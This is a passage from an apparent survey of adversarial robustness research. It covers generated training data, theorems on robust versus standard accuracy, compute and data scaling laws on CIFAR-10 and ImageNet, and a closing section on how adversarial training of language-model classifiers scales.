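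In the Gaussian model, generated data cannot overcome the lower bound on sample complexity, because the bound holds for every algorithm that starts from n labelled examples, including one that fits a generator to them and then trains on its output. A learner that estimates the class centre, samples new points around the estimate and averages them only recovers its original estimate with added noise. The bound does not apply to a learner that also has unlabelled examples, because these, unlike generated examples, are new draws from the true distribution.

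The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that ordinary robust training leaves much of the information in its 50,000 images unused. The generator extracts more of it, helped by the general assumptions about images built into its design. This makes the 2018 explanation of the CIFAR-10 gap less complete, since robust accuracy rose by about ten points without any new photographs.

Where new photographs are available, they still help more than generated images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 21.6% without generated data, 23.4% with images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, and 31.3% with images from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet. The second generator could pass on information from pictures outside the classifier's training set. On ImageNet, where real data are less scarce, Gowal and colleagues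 gained only 0.9 points from generated images.

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that the most robust networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, now all train on generated data. According to the paper, generated images still differ noticeably from real ones, which limits their value. RobustBench ranks resistance to ordinary image corruptions separately, and the leading networks on that list use only rule-based augmentation.

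Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, had the classifier also learn from the diffusion model's internal representations of images. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it complemented the use of generated images. The result fits the idea that the diffusion model has learned something about images that robust training misses.

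### When more data lowers standard accuracy

Some theorems appear to conflict with the idea that more data helps. Chen and colleagues show that the gap on unperturbed test data between a robust and a standard model trained on the same n examples can widen as n grows.

An example with one input coordinate shows the mechanism. The two classes are centred at +1 and −1 with noise of σ = 2, and the adversary can move the input by up to ε = 1.5. The model has one weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss on an example is −ywx. Standard training sets w to +1 or −1, matching the sign of the average of yx. In robust training the adversary adds ε|w| to the loss, so a nonzero w lowers the loss only if that average is above 1.5 or below −1.5. Otherwise w is zero and the model's predictions are no better than guessing.

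With few examples, the average is noisy and often exceeds 1.5 by chance. As the number of examples grows, it approaches its true value of 1, and robust training drops the feature.

| Examples n | Chance that the robust model drops the feature | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Standard accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55.7% | 41.9% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 69% | 55.8% | 46.7% | 63.1% |
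| 16 | 84% | 53.0% | 48.4% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 69.1% |

The gap in standard accuracy grows from under 2 points to 19, even though the robust model improves at robust classification with every row. The adversary is strong enough to make the feature misleading for any model that relies on it, so guessing is the best robust strategy, and a model needs data to learn this.

Chen and colleagues proved the general pattern for Gaussian classes with any number of coordinates. If ε exceeds the class mean in every coordinate, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a fixed limit. If ε is below the mean in every coordinate, the gap grows at first and later shrinks, and the number of examples needed before it starts to shrink grows without bound as ε approaches the mean. In the Bernoulli model, the gap follows the same trend with small oscillations. Their results concern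 the average loss −y⟨w, x⟩, not the error rate.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study the robust model by itself and describe three regimes for its loss on unperturbed data. With a weak adversary, more training data always lowers this loss, while with a strong one it raises the loss once the training set is large enough. For adversaries of intermediate strength, they report that the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data is added. This middle regime is the least certain of the three, because their definition of the robust model produces no such rise in the one-coordinate case. As long as ε is below the class mean, every added example makes the model more likely to use the feature correctly.

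They also built an example that uses the error rate itself. The data sit in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier draws a boundary whose height can differ between columns. In a column without training data, the boundary stays at zero and both points get the right label. Suppose the training set includes a column's positive point, and ε is more than 2μ. To protect the whole box around that point, the boundary has to drop to μ − ε, which is below the negative point, so the negative point gets the wrong label. Each newly sampled column therefore adds an error, and standard accuracy falls from near 100% towards 50%.

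All these results concern accuracy on unperturbed inputs, so they don't contradict the finding that lowering robust error takes more data. The harmful cases also require an adversary strong enough to overturn the features in question. In the column example, the balls around opposite points overlap heavily, with a robustness ratio ρ above 2, whereas ρ is below 1 for the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured. The 2018 Gaussian model is also harmless when its centre has coordinates of ±1 and ε is at most one half, so the gap eventually closes in that case.

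A photograph may contain many features that are individually weaker than ε, which a robustly trained network would learn to ignore. On CIFAR-10, though, extra data has so far narrowed the gap in standard accuracy between robust and standard networks. In experiments by Carmon and colleagues, the robust network's standard accuracy was about 11 points lower than the standard network's without the 500,000 additional images and about 7 points lower with them.

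## How far scale carries robustness

If robust training needs larger networks and more data, the obvious approach is to supply both, along with the compute to use them. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, this approach has raised the best robust accuracy from about 44% in 2017 to about 75%. To estimate how much further it can go, researchers have fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's error from its size, training data and training compute.

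### CIFAR-10 since 2017

RobustBench tests its CIFAR-10 entries with AutoAttack and lowers an entry's score if another attack reduces its accuracy further. Its figures are therefore often lower than those in the original papers. For example, the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with 500,000 extra photographs scores 59.5%, compared with 62.5% in their paper. The wide 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%.

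The current leader, with 73.7%, is a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers deep, with a width factor of 16) trained on 300 million generated images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this network first, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the ranking, none published after 2024.

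| Year | Trained by | Network | Additional images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
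| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Model size and data both raised robust accuracy. The best WideResNet-70-16 on the ranking without extra images reaches 57.6%, so better data and training had added over 13 points to the same design by 2023. With the 100 million extra images of Gowal and colleagues, robust accuracy was 58.5% for a small ResNet-18, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. The ResNet-18 with the extra images did better than the best WideResNet-70-16 without them.

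Robust and standard error both roughly halved between the first and last rows, from 56.0% to 26.3% and from 12.9% to 6.3% respectively. The networks are still wrong about four times as often under attack as on unaltered images, much as in 2017.

Small improvements at the top of the ranking need checking against other attacks. The MeanSparse entry adds a component to the leading network and scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that component lowers this to 73.1%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. A 2021 entry's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when it was tested on adversarial images made for another network.

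Wu, Song and colleagues reported the highest published result, 75.0%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), though RobustBench doesn't list it. They trained a vision transformer (ViT) on the 50 million images that Wang, Pang and colleagues generated. A ViT cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other.

| Network | Passes over the data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
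|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (base) | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L (large) | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Enlarging the network alone added 0.9 points of robust accuracy, and tripling the training time alone added 1.2. Enlarging the network and training it five times as long added 3.7. Judging by the training speeds that Wu, Song and colleagues report, this last network took roughly nine times as much computation as the 2023 record holder, and its robust accuracy was 4.3 points higher.

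### A small return on compute

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks in different configurations on CIFAR-10 to measure how much more compute improves robustness.

- Network size: four WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters.
- Training objective: the min-max loss or TRADES.
- Attack steps in training: 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10.
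- Activation function: ReLU or GELU, a smooth alternative.
- Training length: 100 passes over the data, or 400 passes with averaging of the network's weights over time.
- Data: with or without a million generated images.

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these settings in 70% of the runs, and it accurately predicted the robust accuracy of the rest under AutoAttack. The most useful predictors were generated data, the training objective and the number of parameters. Results varied widely with the objective and weight averaging in runs without generated data, but those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, in runs that used it.

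To find the scaling law, they divided the range of training compute into 19 intervals and kept the most robust network in each. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, the best robust accuracy grew as

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\propto\;C^{\,0.01}.$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, raising 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. The paper concludes that scaling compute is much less effective for robust training than for standard training.

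Taken literally, the law implies that going from 60% to 70% takes about five million times the compute. But the exponent is rounded to two decimals, and because of that rounding alone, the multiple could be anywhere from 29,000 to 24 trillion. Wang, Pang and colleagues had already reached 70.7% with the largest of these architectures, using better generated images and five times as many passes over the data. The law therefore describes the return on compute for one family of training recipes, and a better recipe can shift the whole curve.

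The fit has other weaknesses. Compute varied by only a factor of about a hundred, the law explains 76% of the variation (R² = 0.76), and there are no confidence intervals. The best network reached 60.1%. When Debenedetti and colleagues copied the setup with which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.6%, they got 59.9%. The 3.7-point gap remained unexplained after careful checks of the code, and it is larger than the gain the law predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

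### Size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed scaling law that separates the effect of network size from the effects of data amount and quality. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings of different quality. In nearly all runs the network saw each image only once, so the law measures the benefit of new images rather than repetition.

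They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, F, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. It is zero for a perfect match, and their generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. With p parameters and n training images, the main version of the law for the loss on attacked test images is

$$L=\frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{s}}{n^{b}}+E\,(1+F)^{r}.$$

All letters except p, n and F are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third remains however large the network and dataset become. Poorer images raise the second and third terms.

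Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the law to 40 runs on the best images, then used three other image sets to fit r and s. The fitted law accurately predicted the loss on two image sets held out of the fit. It worked poorly for the worst images, so they also tried a more complicated formula that covers all seven sets. The two formulas lead to similar conclusions.

The law also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training takes about 7,822·p·n operations, compared with 6·p·n for an ordinary language model, because convolutional networks apply each weight at many places in an image and robust training attacks every image in ten steps. Minimizing the loss under this constraint gives

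$$p\propto C^{0.48},\qquad n\propto C^{0.52}.$$

With a hundred times the compute, the network should be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. For the lowest-quality images, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images. Extra compute is then better used to enlarge the network, because more such images add little.

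By this standard, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it saw. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the law to choose a smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, and trained it for longer with the same compute. Its robust accuracy was 71.6%, about one percentage point higher than the record holder's. This supports the law better than a good fit to past runs would, because they chose the network before anyone had trained it.

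So capacity was no longer the main limit at this budget. With a large supply of training images, a robustly trained network can have too many parameters as well as too few. The optimum is fairly flat, though. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and it takes less compute to run.

Bartoldson and colleagues got the 73.7% result by training the WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images, counting repeats. This took over 10²¹ operations, at least five times as many as the 2023 record holder or the smaller network took. Robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than the smaller network's.

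### A ceiling near 90%

As p and n grow without limit, only the third term of the law remains. For perfect images (F = 0), the two formulas give a remaining loss of 0.48 and 0.52, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert into a robust accuracy of about 90%. With one of their best real generators, the remaining loss is about 0.55.

They estimate that even with unlimited perfect data, matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations. This is roughly a billion times the compute of their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

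To find out whether the ceiling comes from the networks or the test itself, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

On average, the people correctly classified 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

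Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid when it no longer shows its labelled class. They counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the right label or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the full test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no recognizable object.

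This undermines the benchmark's assumption that the original label is right everywhere in the box of radius 8/255. The wide spacing of the training images (a ρ of about 0.30) doesn't guarantee that the label is right, because a box can contain a picture that people would assign to another class even if no such picture is in the training set. A network that scored 100% on the benchmark would have to disagree with people about these images.

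Invalid images account for only 28% of the best network's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 points, about the same as before.

The human figure is rough. It comes from only three raters, all of whom belonged to the team. The attack was aimed at the network, so the study doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed for them. The raters were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread 11% to 15% of the originals. About a third of their errors may therefore be due to small, unclear photographs rather than the attack.

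### How far to trust the extrapolation

The runs behind the law used between about 2·10¹⁷ and 2.5·10²⁰ operations, so the estimate of 10³⁰ lies almost ten powers of ten beyond the largest run. The estimate also assumes perfect generated images, which are not available, and a loss that keeps following the same formula. Over the three powers of ten that the runs cover, a loss that levels off at 0.48 can be hard to distinguish from one that keeps falling slowly, so the ceiling is less certain than the advice on how to divide compute between network and data.

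The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human result is suggestive, but the two numbers measure different things. The ceiling is the limit of one architecture under one training method. The human result depends on images that an attack produced against one network, and attacking a different network would have produced different images.

A new architecture could also change the law's constants. Bartoldson and colleagues studied only WideResNets and say that other models and datasets need testing. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 75.0% with a transformer, but they also used a great deal of compute, so their result doesn't show that transformers avoid the slow growth. It is safer to conclude that with present methods each further point on CIFAR-10 takes much more compute than the last, though it is still unknown where the curve ends.

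### ImageNet and web-scale data

Almost all the additional data in the leading CIFAR-10 results is generated. Robust training on large collections of photographs shows the effect of adding new real images.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a billion-parameter ViT on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from a previous best of 59.6% to 71.0%, and standard accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.9%. The network took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best.

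Two changes made this training feasible. For most of it, the network trained on shrunken images, with a PGD attack of only one or two steps. A short final stage used full-size images and three steps. On ImageNet, a network trained on quarter-area images had a robust accuracy of 39.3%, which rose to 52.5% with the final stage. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

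Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its own caption among those in the batch. A text encoder from an earlier image-text model turned the captions into vectors and stayed fixed during training. To classify an image, the network compares it with the names of the classes.

Wang, Li and colleagues also increased network size, dataset size and training length in separate steps. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. ImageNet-1K is the usual set of 1.3 million images, ImageNet-21K has about 13 million, and LAION-400M is a collection of captioned web images.

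| Network | Training data | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (base) | ImageNet-1K | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L (large) | ImageNet-1K | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H (huge) | ImageNet-1K | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | Plus ImageNet-21K | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | Plus ImageNet-21K, longer training | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | Plus ImageNet-21K, longer training | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | Plus LAION-400M, longer training | 8.8 | 62.2% |
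| ViT-H | Plus DataComp-1B, longer training | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same increase in model size added 2.2 points. Extra capacity therefore helped much only when there was enough data to use it, as the CIFAR-10 law would suggest. Replacing ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-21K also added 1.4 points to ViT-L with no extra compute, so more varied images help even when the network sees the same number of them.

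From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rises by 15.7 points for 77 times the compute, or about 8 points for each factor of ten. This is a much larger gain than on CIFAR-10, and Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation. However, the radius is half as large, so attacks are weaker, and the training images are real rather than generated. Experiments on TinyImageNet by Wang, Pang and colleagues also suggest that information from outside the original training set helps more than images generated from that set.

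Which architecture is more robust also depends on scale. When trained on ImageNet-1K alone, a convolutional network similar in size to ViT-B was 1.7 points more robust than it. With LAION-400M, a larger version of the convolutional network was 3.7 points less robust than ViT-L.

Later researchers applied robust training to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text and can classify images into classes it wasn't specifically trained on. Earlier attempts mostly added a short period of robust training at the end. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead used adversarial images from the start of CLIP's training on web-scale data, which made the model significantly more robust while preserving its ability to handle new classes. Language models that used this version of CLIP to process images also became more robust.

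Training from scratch is expensive, and much of the work still adapts existing models. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports results for a fairly small CLIP model trained further on adversarially perturbed web images and their captions. Its robust accuracy averaged 38.4% over several datasets and three attacks, and its standard accuracy was 55.8%. Neither figure is comparable with the 71.0% on ImageNet, because this model was tested on datasets it hadn't trained on.

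### Models without robust training

Scaling results for ordinary vision models don't show how scale affects robust training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, almost all without robust training. The test images included ones with shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, and blur or other common corruptions, as well as artistic renderings of the same objects.

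Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had originally got right. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models are usually trained on more data, so these effects overlap. When they fitted both together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of parameters fell only to 12.5.

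Most of these changes are random or fixed in advance, and none is found by searching a box around the image for the worst point. A model can withstand nearly all random changes and still fail on a tailored one, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. The 2025 laws are therefore evidence that scale helps with unusual images, but they provide little evidence about robust accuracy against an adversary. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

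### Language models

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. Attacks on language models instead search for wording that makes the model give the wrong answer, and the adversary's strength depends on how long the search runs.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how model size affects the robustness of text classifiers. Larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. During adversarial training, they needed fewer adversarial examples to improve but more total compute, because finding and learning from each example takes more computation in a larger model.

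Howe and colleagues also compared how attack and defence scale with compute. In spam detection, doubling both sides' compute favoured the attacker at every model size they tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew and adversarial training continued, so they suggest that defence might eventually gain the advantage. They are extrapolating from the trend, as no model in the study had reached that point.

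*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the same data to measure how the resources needed for a fixed level of robustness grow with model size. Canale registered the analysis and its decision rule before looking at any outcome. The models are classifiers based on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text at every size, and range from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

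In each round of adversarial training, an automated search attacked 200 examples and the model then trained on a mixture of original and attacked text. Canale counted the compute used for the attacks and the training until the attack succeeded on at most 10% of test examples. The success rate also had to stay that low at the next check, with accuracy on unaltered text within 2 points of its starting value. He then fitted the total compute as a power of p.

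| Task | Model sizes | Exponent | 95% interval | Cost for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (main analysis) | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

An exponent below 1 means that the compute needed for robustness grows more slowly than model size p. On the spam task, the number of training examples needed fell as p^(−0.42), but each example took more compute. Pythia's original training compute is proportional to p, so the compute a defender needs for robustness fell from about 0.3% of that original amount at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. The absolute amount still rises, which is consistent with the finding of Howe and colleagues that larger models use compute less efficiently.

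The interval for the spam exponent, widened to account for eight separate analyses, runs from 0.30 to 0.89. Under the registered rule, three of the tasks count as needing relatively fewer resources as scale increases. The word-length comparison is undecided because its widened interval reaches 0.93.

The training recipe also changed with size, which probably makes the exponents too low. The smallest models went through 60 rounds with slowly strengthening attacks, and the largest through only 5, so the small models may have used more compute than they needed. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the recipe change lowered the exponents. The spam task had only two runs per size. Canale doesn't extend the result to chat assistants or to today's largest models.

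Increasing model size didn't make up for training against a weak attack. Models trained against a weaker, random search didn't reduce the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target at any size, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern in images, where widening an FGSM-trained network left its accuracy under PGD at zero.
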